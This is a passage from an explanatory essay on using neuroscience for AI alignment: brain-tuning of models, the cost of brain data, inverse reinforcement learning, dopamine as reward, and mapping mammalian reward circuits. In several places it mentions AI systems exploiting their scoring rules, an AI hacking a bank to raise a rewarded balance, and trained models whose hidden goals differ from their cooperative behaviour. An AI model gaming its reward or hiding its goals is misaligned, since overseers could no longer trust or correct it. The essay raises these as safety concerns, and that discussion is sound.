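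### Speech models tuned on fMRI

The best evidence that human brain data can improve a language model comes from speech models. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from a radio show. They took three speech models of about 90 million parameters each (Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper) and added a layer that predicted the listener's brain activity from the audio. They then trained a separate copy of each model for every listener to reduce the squared error of its predictions across 30,000 to 50,000 small volumes of brain tissue.

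On a story left out of training, the tuned Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT matched activity in the brain's later language regions, which deal with meaning, about 30% better than the originals. Whisper showed no significant gain. In all three models, the match depended less on simple properties of the sound, such as its frequencies, after tuning. The tuned models also did better at recognising speech, identifying words and understanding spoken commands, but not consistently at recognising emotions.

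Moussa and colleagues checked whether the brain data were responsible for the improvement. Models tuned on brain recordings that had been misaligned with the audio did not improve on these tasks, and models given more training on the stories' audio alone performed about as well as the originals. The effect is large for so little data, since the stories amount to less than 0.7% of the audio on which Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were originally trained.

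*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) trained one model on fMRI data from three listeners together, with about 16 hours from each. For new listeners, the tuned model needed roughly a fifth of the fMRI data to equal the original model's best match to their brain activity. With all the data, the match improved by up to 50%. It also improved for 16 people from a different dataset. *RABBiT*, a 2026 successor, uses brain-tuning to predict how people's brains respond to speech when researchers have few or no recordings of them.

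These results are useful for neuroscience, but an engineer can tune a speech model more cheaply on a text model's representations than on brain data. Moussa and Toneva also tuned a speech model on the text model Llama 2's internal representations of the same stories. On the two language tasks they tested, the brain-tuned model needed a large share of the fMRI data to match the Llama-tuned one, and it did not clearly outperform it. None of the tasks in either study measured safety.

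### Text models and moral judgement

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) first tried to make text models less like the brain. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a small version of Llama, with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading radio stories. They trained each model to keep predicting words while removing whatever helped it predict the readers' brain activity. A control model was trained the same way, but with the brain images in the wrong order.

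Across more than 200 language datasets, the models that had lost their resemblance to the brain did worse overall than the controls, though the results for GPT-2 were weaker. Merlin and Toneva conclude that the resemblance is necessary for linguistic competence. But language areas of the brain respond to grammar and meaning, so removing everything that predicts their activity from a model will probably remove some of its information about grammar and meaning too. That could explain the worse performance without showing that brain recordings can teach a model anything new.

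They also tuned the models towards the brain data, and these versions beat the controls in every setting. They did better than the original models, which are what a developer would start from, in most settings and worse in some.

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, came closest to addressing a safety question. An earlier neuroscience study had scanned volunteers as they read about harmful, impure and neutral acts and rated how wrong each one was. Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned four text models on these scans, on a set of everyday moral questions called ETHICS, or on both. They made 450 training runs.

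Adding the fMRI data did not consistently improve the models' scores. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% on the standard test questions with the data and 79.0% without it, while the largest model, DeBERTa, averaged 52.9% with it and 64.1% without it. Scores varied so much between runs of the same model that neither difference is strong evidence that the data helped or hurt.

Karpov and colleagues also took a more informative measurement, testing how well the models' internal activity predicted brain scans held out of training. For DeBERTa, the correlation was 0.271 before any tuning and 0.273 after tuning on both kinds of data. For BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, it fell slightly. The tuning didn't make the models more brain-like, so the experiment couldn't show whether a more brain-like model makes better moral judgements. Karpov and colleagues call for more data, and Mineault and colleagues also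 suspect there was too little.

Even a clear success would have left the main safety question open, because ETHICS tests whether a model can tell what people consider wrong, not whether it acts accordingly.

### Similarity judgements, without a scanner

Researchers can also collect richer behavioural data. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) starts from a task that requires only a screen. A person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, which shows which two they consider most alike.

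The team learned a simple transformation of a large image model's internal representations, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, that made the model's similarities agree with people's choices and with how uncertain those choices were. The adjusted model predicted 61.7% of new choices, when disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. The team then used it to sort ImageNet's photographs into clusters and generate choices for new sets of three, which turned a fairly small set of human answers into a training set of almost any size. With the adjusted model as the teacher, the team fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce its choices.

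Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the original and tuned models against new judgements from 473 people. On sets that mixed very different things, the original models agreed with the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the tuned models 66% to 69%. One original model had placed lizards near plants of similar colour and texture, and after tuning it placed them near other animals. The tuned models also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning a category from a single example. On a collection of unaltered photographs that image models often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

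The team also compared the models' uncertainty with people's response times, since people take longer over choices they find difficult. On the same mixed sets, the correlations were no higher than 0.18 for the original models but around 0.5 after tuning, although the team hadn't trained the models on response times. Behaviour can evidently carry some information about how people decide. In another example from Mineault and colleagues, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. A network trained to attend to those parts relied less on fragile features and resisted some adversarial attacks better. The distinction between behaviour as outcome and brain activity as process is therefore less sharp than the proposal suggests.

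Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that a model that copied human judgement too closely would also copy its flaws. Their models also ignore context, a limitation that *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses.

### Bits per dollar

Mineault and colleagues think brain data would be worth collecting when behaviour can't reveal the information, or when brain data provide more information for the money. For the price comparison, they set a threshold of 10 bits per second, an estimate of the most that people convey through a wide range of deliberate actions. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The threshold may be too low, since they also cite an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech.

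The comparison itself is simple:

bits per dollar = bits per second × 3,600 / cost per hour

They describe fMRI as expensive but give no prices. Suppose an hour in a scanner costs $600 and an hour of an online worker's time costs $15. The best fMRI text decoding they found runs at 6.95 bits per second, which gives about 42 bits per dollar. The online worker's behaviour, at 10 bits per second, gives 2,400 bits per dollar, nearly 58 times as much. The table uses their figures to show what each method would have to cost, in total, to match the online worker.

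| Method | What researchers decoded | Bits per second | Break-even cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Speech | 13.33 | $20.00 |
| Implanted electrodes | Handwriting | 6.56 | $9.84 |
| fMRI | Text | 6.95 | $10.43 |
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp) | Spelling | 1.31 | $1.97 |
| fNIRS (infrared light through the skull) | One of three classes | 0.078 | $0.12 |

The person in the scanner must also be paid, and if they earn $15 an hour, fMRI would lose this comparison even if the scanner were free. The best speech implant would win only if surgery, equipment and staff together cost less than $5 an hour.

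The bar overstates how much information behavioural data provides per dollar, though, because real labelling yields far fewer than 10 bits per second. Choosing the odd one out of three pictures conveys at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At three seconds per choice, the online worker provides about 127 bits per dollar, only three times the fMRI figure.

The fMRI figure may also be too high. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) found that a small Llama model decoding fMRI data into text tended to predict plausible words instead of using the noisy brain signal. Such a decoder can get words right that the brain data never supplied.

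A larger problem is that these decoding rates measure how well a machine recovers letters, words or pictures that a person saw, heard or was trying to produce. An experimenter usually knows these already or could ask. Nobody has a comparable figure for doubt, intent or moral unease, which are what researchers want brain data to reveal.

Donoso argues that the right price to consider is the extra cost of adding a recording to a feedback session a company already pays for. By that measure, an EEG headset might be cheap. If it added $3 to a session that costs $15 an hour, it would have to make the ratings at least 20% more informative, or the company would do better to buy more ratings.

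In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used EEG headsets to predict whether people were satisfied with AI-generated images. Ten people each looked at 130 images and pressed a button to give their answer. The best classifier predicted the answer with 81% accuracy from the EEG recorded just before the press. If both answers are equally common, a prediction that accurate gives about 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from the button press itself. The team used the predictions to decide when an image generator should try again, but did not retrain the generator.

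A button works better than Zhang and colleagues' system for anyone who can press one. They designed the system for people who can't, such as those with advanced motor neurone disease, but all ten of their participants were healthy. Two fNIRS projects have a similar appeal because the person only has to watch. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) relates an observer's signals to how well an artificial agent is performing, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses such signals to train a robot from a limited set of earlier recordings.

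### When a recording could be worth its price

Brain data are a poor substitute for labels that people can give, but there is a stronger case for using them to get information that people can't or won't give, such as an annotator's unspoken doubt, a moral view that differs from the one they state, or the cues behind a skill they can't explain.

Researchers would still need a way to tell whether a decoder had found the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues trained their decoder on button presses, so it learned to predict what people reported. A decoder for unreported doubt needs examples in which the researchers know about the doubt from another source.

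Brain data would also reveal things people may have good reason to keep to themselves. Donoso points out that people choose what they write and say, while brain activity is an automatic, unfiltered product of thought that might even predict their actions. Most existing recordings come from scientific or medical research. Donoso calls for reassessing the risks before anyone trains AI models on them, and for stronger consent procedures and protection for freedom of thought.

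Mineault and colleagues recommend recording each person for at least tens of hours because the signals are so noisy. At the assumed scanner price, 50 hours would cost $30,000 per participant. They suggest spending some of that time on games that involve cooperation, ethics and reasoning about other minds, including Diplomacy and poker. Poker would help with the labelling problem, since researchers can see a player's cards and work out which bets are probably bluffs without asking.

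## Inferring the brain's reward and loss functions

Fine-tuning a model on people's judgements or brain activity gives it examples of what people concluded in particular cases. Another approach is to look for the goals behind those conclusions and build suitable ones into AI systems. These goals are the quantities that a brain learns to increase or reduce. Engineers write such goals either as a reward function, which a system learns to increase, or as a loss function, which training reduces.

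### Copying goals instead of behaviour

If a robot learns a person's route to the shops by copying recorded walks, the recordings won't help when roadworks close the usual street. A robot that had learned that the person wants groceries and dislikes traffic could plan another route. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued more generally that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a rule for what to do in every situation, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences.

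Mineault and colleagues add that a loss function doesn't depend on hardware. The brain's architecture and learning rules may suit only living cells, but a goal can in principle carry over to a silicon chip. They illustrate the benefit of humanlike rewards with a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. If its rewards were more like a person's, each additional paperclip might be worth less to it, and it might avoid causing suffering or making drastic, irreversible changes.

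This compactness is also risky, because an error in a reward function can affect every decision the system makes, whereas one bad example among thousands of recorded actions mostly affects similar situations.

### Matching trained networks to the brain

Researchers can look for the brain's loss functions by training networks on different tasks and checking which network's internal activity best matches the brain's. If a network trained to recognise objects matches better than one trained to judge distances, that is some evidence that the visual system learns to recognise objects.

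Researchers compare them by showing the same images to the network and to an animal or person. They then fit a readout, as with a digital twin, here to predict the brain's responses from the activity in one layer of the network. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new images, corrected for noise in the recordings.

Linsley, Feng and Serre describe an early success of the method in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025). A network trained only to classify objects matched neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better than a network trained directly to predict neural responses. Martin Schrimpf later developed Brain-Score, a public benchmark for such comparisons, as his doctoral project at MIT. Researchers upload vision or language models to the platform to see how closely the models resemble brain activity and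 human choices across dozens of datasets, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*.

Ideally, rising scores would lead researchers towards the brain's own loss functions. But when Mineault and colleagues plotted visual Brain-Scores on nine datasets in 2024, they found that the scores had been flat for six years. They offered three possible explanations:

- The models may be too similar. Most were built for engineering purposes and have converged on much the same representations, so comparing them gives little indication of what to change.
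- The scores may not distinguish between loss functions. In one language study, a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain responses to podcasts. The listeners spoke only English.
- The scores may be noisy. Small changes to the scoring method can reorder the models, and a readout often has far more weights than there are observations to fit them.

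Each explanation leads to a problem of *identifiability*, in which several loss functions fit the brain data about equally well, so researchers can't tell which one the brain uses.

Later results have mostly made the problem look worse. Linsley and colleagues found that networks became better models of IT as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variance in neural responses. Above that level, more accurate networks matched IT less well. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared a second set of recordings with hundreds of networks, 111 of them about as accurate as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people at classifying the images, matched IT no better than a network from 2019.

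They think the most accurate networks rely on cues that people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. Ordinary progress in computer vision no longer improves the match with IT, but the match did improve when they trained networks to use the parts of a picture that people had marked as important.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested more than 600 vision models on eight datasets. Larger models and more training images raised the scores at first, but the gains shrank toward a plateau on every dataset. An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), had found that the models' choices kept becoming more like people's even as the similarity between their internal activity and the brain's levelled off.

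In the 2026 study, some of the most widely used models reached similar scores even though one type had learned from unlabelled images and another from captioned ones. The largest gains came from giving the readout more brain data without changing the network. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether the network had the right loss function. Adding brain data to the network's own training raised one model's average score only from 0.529 to 0.535, and its accuracy at classifying images fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

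Other work has weakened the original inference about object recognition. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) found that training on spatial properties also produced a good match to the ventral stream, the visual pathway that neuroscientists associate with recognising objects. Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026), in *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, reported that models designed by hand can still match V1 more closely than trained deep neural networks do.

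Better tests can separate some of the candidates. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. In most brain regions, several very different models had about equally good top scores. The team then checked whether a model that matched one region also had that region's pattern of similarities to all the others. A good model of V1, for example, shouldn't match the higher visual areas equally well. These patterns were stable from person to person, but no model fully reproduced them. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the best scores in the ordinary comparison, failed the new test for most regions. The remaining models still differ in architecture and training data as well as loss function, so the test doesn't show which difference matters.

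Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical reason for more optimism, starting from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Suppose two networks solve the same task, and a linear map converts one network's activity into the other's at two successive layers. If the task requires at least *m* of the *d* units in the earlier layer, at least *m*/*d* of those units match units in the other network one to one. For example, if the task requires 600 of 1,000 units, at least 60% match. They also prove that, in networks with no spare capacity, a linear match at the final layer extends back through the earlier ones.

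This may explain why trained networks resemble brains at all, but finding a loss function requires inferring the task from the resemblance. If many hard visual tasks lead to nearly the same representation, a good match is weak evidence for which of them the brain learned. Without the assumptions, networks that perform the same function can have completely different internal representations, according to *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026).

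Mineault and colleagues recommend datasets designed to distinguish between models, a much wider range of loss functions, and experiments that intervene in the brain. Even if this work fully succeeded in visual cortex, it would only show what the brain learns to perceive. Researchers have to study an animal's choices or its reward system to find out what the animal wants.

### Working backwards from behaviour

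In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers record behaviour and look for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good strategy. Engineers have used the method to infer what human drivers care about and then guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The problem has no unique solution. If every outcome had a reward of zero, every action would be equally good, so a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell first dealt with this by choosing a reward under which the expert's strategy beat every alternative by a clear margin. Many later methods assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better action:

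*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *b*))

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward a person expects from taking action *a* in situation *s*, β measures how strongly differences in expected reward affect their choices, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. The formula then gives β × (*Q*(tea) − *Q*(coffee)) = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. They could prefer tea by 1 unit with β = 1, or by 0.1 units with β = 10. They might even prefer coffee but believe the coffee machine is broken.

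Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem for safety. If a method assumes that a smoker who wants to quit is acting rationally, it will infer that they value smoking more than quitting. An AI system that adopted the inferred reward would help them smoke.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by observing the same person or animal in settings where the same actions have different consequences. The 2026 review cites a proof that if those consequences differ enough between settings, the inferred reward will also work in new settings, even when researchers can't fully identify the true reward.

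Newer methods also allow for changing goals. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes some that assume several hidden intentions, and *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) presents one that recovers a time-varying reward. The second method has to estimate the value of every possible state, so its reward calculation is practical only for a limited set of states, such as positions in a maze. Mineault and colleagues had named this restriction as a main weakness of the whole approach.

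They thought brain recordings could help, but few researchers had combined them with behavioural data. *NeuRL* (2022) is one attempt. It first infers a reward from behaviour and then learns to predict that reward from neural firing. Any error in the inferred reward therefore becomes part of what the neural decoder learns, which limits what the recordings can add.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to control brain-like AI, doubts that the method would help much with superintelligence. In a comment on his post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he points out that a machine with a self-taught model of the world has no labels showing which parts of it represent humans or human values. He also isn't convinced that a machine would be safe if it learned what a particular person wants to do now and then wanted the same thing.

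### Recovering reward from dopamine

Dopamine neurons offer a more direct measurement. Many of them fire more than usual when an animal receives an unexpected reward, and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. As Jensen notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), neuroscientists have interpreted this activity as a *reward prediction error* since the 1990s. In temporal-difference learning, the error is

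δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the reward received on moving from state *s* to state *s*′. *V* is the total future reward the animal expects from a state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording δ and working backwards to the reward:

*r* = δ − γ*V*(*s*′) + *V*(*s*)

Suppose *V*(*s*) = 4, *V*(*s*′) = 5, γ = 0.9 and the recorded error is 1.5. The reward is then 1.5 − 4.5 + 4 = 1.0. If both states were instead worth 3, the same dopamine signal would imply a reward of 1.5 − 2.7 + 3 = 1.8, so the recording alone isn't enough to determine the reward.

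A 1999 result by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell shows when this ambiguity matters. They studied *reward shaping*, in which engineers add extra rewards to help a system learn faster, and proved that adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, never changes which strategy is best. Each step adds a bonus for arriving in a state, and the next step subtracts it. Over a long run only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no later action can change.

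The two answers above differ in just this way. Subtracting the second set of values from the first gives Φ(*s*) = 1 and Φ(*s*′) = 2. Then 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, which is the difference between 1.0 and 1.8. A perfect planner would therefore behave the same with either reward function, provided the researchers had assumed consistent values for every state.

The difference still matters for safety because real systems plan imperfectly, and shaping can change what they learn and how quickly. Shaping also makes rewards harder to screen. The dopamine signal is a shaped version of the reward, with Φ = *V*, so it may be large at the sound of a food dispenser and absent when the food arrives. If researchers deleted the rewards for aggressive acts from a shaped function, the remaining bonuses might no longer cancel, and the system could learn something nobody intended.

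Shaping also complicates the evidence from mice. In 2023, Markowitz and colleagues used recorded dopamine as the reward for a simulated agent, which reproduced the animals' sequences of behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead inferred rewards from the behaviour of freely moving mice and compared them with recorded dopamine. The inferred rewards tracked dopamine better when the method allowed for the skew in rodent dopamine signals. Neither result can settle whether dopamine is a reward or a prediction error, because in theory using either as the reward leads to the same best behaviour.

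Researchers would need an independent measure of value to separate the two. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) cites brain-imaging studies that found signals related to expected value in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. Recording from those areas and from dopamine neurons at the same time could help estimate *V*, although researchers would still have to convert both signals to the same scale. Choices between a small reward now and a larger one later would help estimate γ. Researchers would also need to measure hunger and thirst, because a drop of water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

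Experimenters can also arrange for the animal to end in a state worth the same as the one it started in. The formula then becomes *r* = δ + (1 − γ)*V*. With the numbers above, a value of 3 gives a reward of 1.8 and a value of 4 gives 1.9, so a mistake about *V* matters much less. The rewards should also be unexpected, because once an animal predicts a reward perfectly, δ is zero and the dopamine recording no longer provides information about the reward's size.

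All of this assumes that dopamine carries the prediction error in the equation. Mineault and colleagues warn that dopamine signals vary between neurons, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes suggested that no part of the brain does temporal-difference learning. The Transmitter's *Reward prediction error* page lists a discussion of research suggesting that dopamine helps animals "look back" to find the causes of events. If that is dopamine's main role, the value the equation produces won't be the reward.

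### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Adult brains and behaviour combine innate goals with what the animal has learned. Byrnes thinks researchers should look for the innate part directly. In *Two subsystems*, a post last revised in January 2026, he assigns more than 90% of the human brain to a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random at birth and become useful through experience. The rest is the *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which runs innate reactions and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. By this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

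Byrnes argues that each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. Mice flee from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The genome can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nothing determines in advance which of its neurons will represent birds. The steering subsystem therefore uses the superior colliculus, a simpler, innate visual system in the brainstem.

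Social motives raise the same difficulty in a harder form. In his Asterisk essay, Adam Marblestone imagines making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The steering subsystem produces the sense of shame, but it has no representation of a "scientist" or of admiration. Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits he calls *Thought Assessors*, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone described the process to Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, using the fear of spiders:

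1. A small, dark object moves quickly towards someone. The steering subsystem detects it and makes the person flinch.
2. A Thought Assessor receives activity from the learning subsystem and learns which patterns tend to come just before a flinch. Neurons that represent spiders become part of its prediction.
3. Later, someone says there is a spider on the person's back. The word activates the same neurons, and the Thought Assessor triggers the innate fear without any moving object.

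Shame and friendship could develop in a similar way from innate responses to faces, voices and simple signs of friendliness. In one of Byrnes's more detailed examples, the steering subsystem may trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as in tickling or play-fighting. A Thought Assessor could gradually extend the response to jokes and awkward conversations.

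Some findings in animals fit this account. Young songbirds remember an older bird's song and practise until they can copy it. Their dopamine neurons signal whether a note was closer to the remembered song than expected, and these signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. So the reward depends on a learned memory and on the social situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate signals to different parts of a learning centre. In mice, Catherine Dulac's laboratory has found circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company.

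These results support parts of the theory, namely that brains compute some rewards internally, use several teaching signals and have innate social drives. No experiment has shown that a Thought Assessor connects the concept of an admired colleague to shame. Marblestone told Patel that the theory is "very speculative" and that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be.

### What developers would have to copy

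Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three groups. Some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence. Others, including the social instincts behind kindness and guilt, exist in people but aren't necessary for it. His evidence is that some high-functioning sociopaths are intelligent and understand ethics well, but aren't motivated by it. The last group contains everything a programmer could invent, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

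He concludes that brain-like AI will have inhuman motives by default. Developers have a commercial reason to copy the learning subsystem and add curiosity, but they can build a capable system without working out how kindness develops. Rewarding the system for the bank balance would work at first, until it became competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank. The argument assumes that developers will build this kind of AI, as he expects, and do the easiest thing first, but not that they are malicious.

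Byrnes's recent revisions keep the division into two subsystems. In 2024 he added a comparison between the steering subsystem and "business logic", the specific rules software needs for jobs such as filing taxes. In January 2026 he added a forecast that superintelligent brain-like AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he allowed that it could be sooner or later. He also linked to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, in which he complains that most researchers in reinforcement learning and NeuroAI never propose a reward function that would make such a system safe.

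Marblestone's "sweet lesson" is that brains contain their own teachers, and that AI researchers could learn from how these work. In the Asterisk essay, he suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, to see which differences go with more cooperative behaviour. He thinks testing Byrnes's ideas properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He and Andrew Payne have since proposed mapping the steering circuits of five mammals.

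### The evidence from cell types

The strongest anatomical argument for the theory comes from counts of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) draws on atlases that classify cells across the whole mouse brain by the genes they express. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons, but deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types.

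Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law, in which the number of cell types grows as *N*^*a*, where *N* is the number of neurons. In learning areas *a* is below 1, so cell types increase more slowly than neurons, while in steering areas *a* is above 1, so they increase faster. To take invented values, an area with ten times as many neurons would have about twice as many types if *a* were 0.3, and about 16 times as many if *a* were 1.2. Chen and Macosko think the difference arises because a learning system can grow by repeating the same circuit, while each innate drive or reflex needs its own.

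Stimulation experiments support a link with motivation. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itch, nausea and a state resembling loneliness by stimulating specific groups of cells. Electrical stimulation of the same deep regions in people has caused sudden despair, shame and extreme generosity.

However, the variety of cell types doesn't show how many of them produce rewards. Some types control breathing or digestion, and Chen and Macosko use swallowing as an example of a behaviour that needs specialised circuits. A brainstem with no social drives might still contain many cell types. Their interpretation also isn't independent support for Byrnes, since they thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. The cell atlases are independent evidence of where the variety is, but they don't show what it is for.

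### Objections and replies

A human reward function, if there is one, is much more complicated than the single number *r*. Mineault and colleagues point out that people have separate drives for food, sleep, affection and many other things, and that these change with age and social situation. Many are also *homeostatic*, which means that they weaken as the body approaches a healthy level. A simple version rewards an animal for moving closer to that level:

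*r* = |*h** − *h*| − |*h** − *h*′|

Here *h**  is the target, and *h* and *h*′ are the levels before and after an action. With a target of 10, a drink that raises an animal's water level from 4 to 7 has a reward of 3. The same drink at a level of 9 raises it to 12, for a reward of −1. Someone who recorded only the drinking would see the same action both times, even though one reward is positive and the other negative.

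An AI system may not need a complete human reward function, since it has no use for drives like thirst. That would make the task smaller, and neuroscientists have already begun to trace the circuits for individual drives in flies and mice. But the drives that matter most for safety, such as affection and parental care, are among those they understand least.

Innate human drives also include aggression and a desire for status. Byrnes would edit the list of drives before giving it to a machine, and Mineault and colleagues also want to leave out the harmful parts. Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as a set of checks and balances among opposing drives. If they are right, removing one drive could strengthen others in unexpected ways. Someone also has to decide which drives are harmful. A willingness to fight helps a parent defend a child, and neuroscience can't settle whether an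 AI system should have a similar drive.

Even a good reward function doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the intended goal. Chen and Macosko compare AI systems that exploit their scoring rules with people who eat refined sugar, which satisfies a drive that evolved to secure nutrition. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which develop through a long interaction between drives and learning. He says nobody yet knows how to write an innate drive that would reliably keep a powerful AI under control.

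He replies that this is a reason to study reward functions before anyone builds such a system. People with unusual social instincts often have unusual motives, so the drives evidently matter. But two people with similar drives can end up with very different values, so developers who copied human drives would also have to work out which parts of a human upbringing to copy.

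## Mapping the reward circuits of five mammals

To copy a mammal's social drives, or to leave out the harmful ones, engineers would need to know how the circuits behind them work. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of those circuits for any mammal. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (August 2025), Marblestone and Payne proposed making one for each of five mammals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the plan in a collection of projects to prepare the world for advanced AI.

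The project would map the neurons of five small brains and the synapses where they connect, and put the maps online for anyone to use. Marblestone and Payne chose animals with contrasting social instincts:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to the primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies

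They call these five species, but the two mice make it four. The work would take five years:

1. Buy and install the microscopes, test the preparation of samples, and release pilot images of about 10 cubic millimetres of brain.
2. Finish the male mouse, with labels for the major neurotransmitters and cell types.
3. Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer that AI laboratories can search.
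4. Add three more species, and invite alignment researchers to a public event to look for recurring steering circuits.
5. Finish the datasets, open the facility to outside users at cost, and plan further uses with government agencies.

The schedule gives no date for the female mouse.

The total budget is $150 million, about $50 million for equipment and $100 million for staff, supplies, computing and data. Congress would add $30 million a year to the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which would set up a focused research organization under its existing power to sign flexible contracts. Marblestone and Payne argue that no company could capture most of the benefit from a free map, and that university laboratories can't commit dozens of engineers to one goal for five years.

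Both men have a stake in the idea. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which creates focused research organizations, and Payne runs one of them, E11 Bio, whose methods the project would use. They know the technology well, but their cost estimates need checking against independent estimates.

### From a wiring diagram to safer AI

Marblestone and Payne argue that training a language model on people's ratings changes its outward behaviour but may leave its hidden goals untouched. They compare such a model to a sociopath who passes for cooperative. In their view, a map of the mammalian steering subsystem, with its several competing rewards, would supply "a reference design for robust synthetic motivational systems".

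Using the map to make AI safer would take at least four more steps. Researchers would have to find the circuits that produce social rewards, compare them between species, work out what reward function they compute, and show that an AI system trained with a similar function behaves better. The proposal largely assumes three of these steps and makes a real argument only for the comparison, on the grounds that studying several species would keep researchers from mistaking one animal's peculiarities for a general rule.

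Even the comparison is weaker than it looks, because voles and mole-rats differ in eyesight, diet and habitat as well as in social life, and the project would map only one individual of each. If the vole had an unusual connection in its hypothalamus, nobody could tell from the map whether it was related to monogamy. Closely related animals would make a cleaner comparison because they have fewer irrelevant differences. In September 2026, MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced a map that lets researchers compare male and female fruit flies of the same species synapse by synapse.

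The last step, from animal to machine, has received the least attention. A vole's bonding circuits respond to smell, touch and hormones. A language model has none of these, so engineers would have to invent equivalents. They would also have to decide which species' instincts to use. Naked mole-rats, for example, cooperate closely within a colony but can be violent towards mole-rats from other colonies.

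A complete map seems more likely to offer a modest benefit, which is to test whether the brain has the two-way pathways between learning and steering areas that Byrnes's theory requires. Their absence would be strong evidence against the theory, but finding them would not show what their signals mean.

### Why proofreading dominates the cost

Electron microscopy is the standard method because the parts of a synapse that researchers need to see are 20 to 30 nanometres across, too small for an ordinary light microscope. Technicians preserve and stain a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices less than 100 nanometres thick, and photograph every slice. Software combines the photographs into a three-dimensional image and traces each cell through it, and people then correct the tracing.

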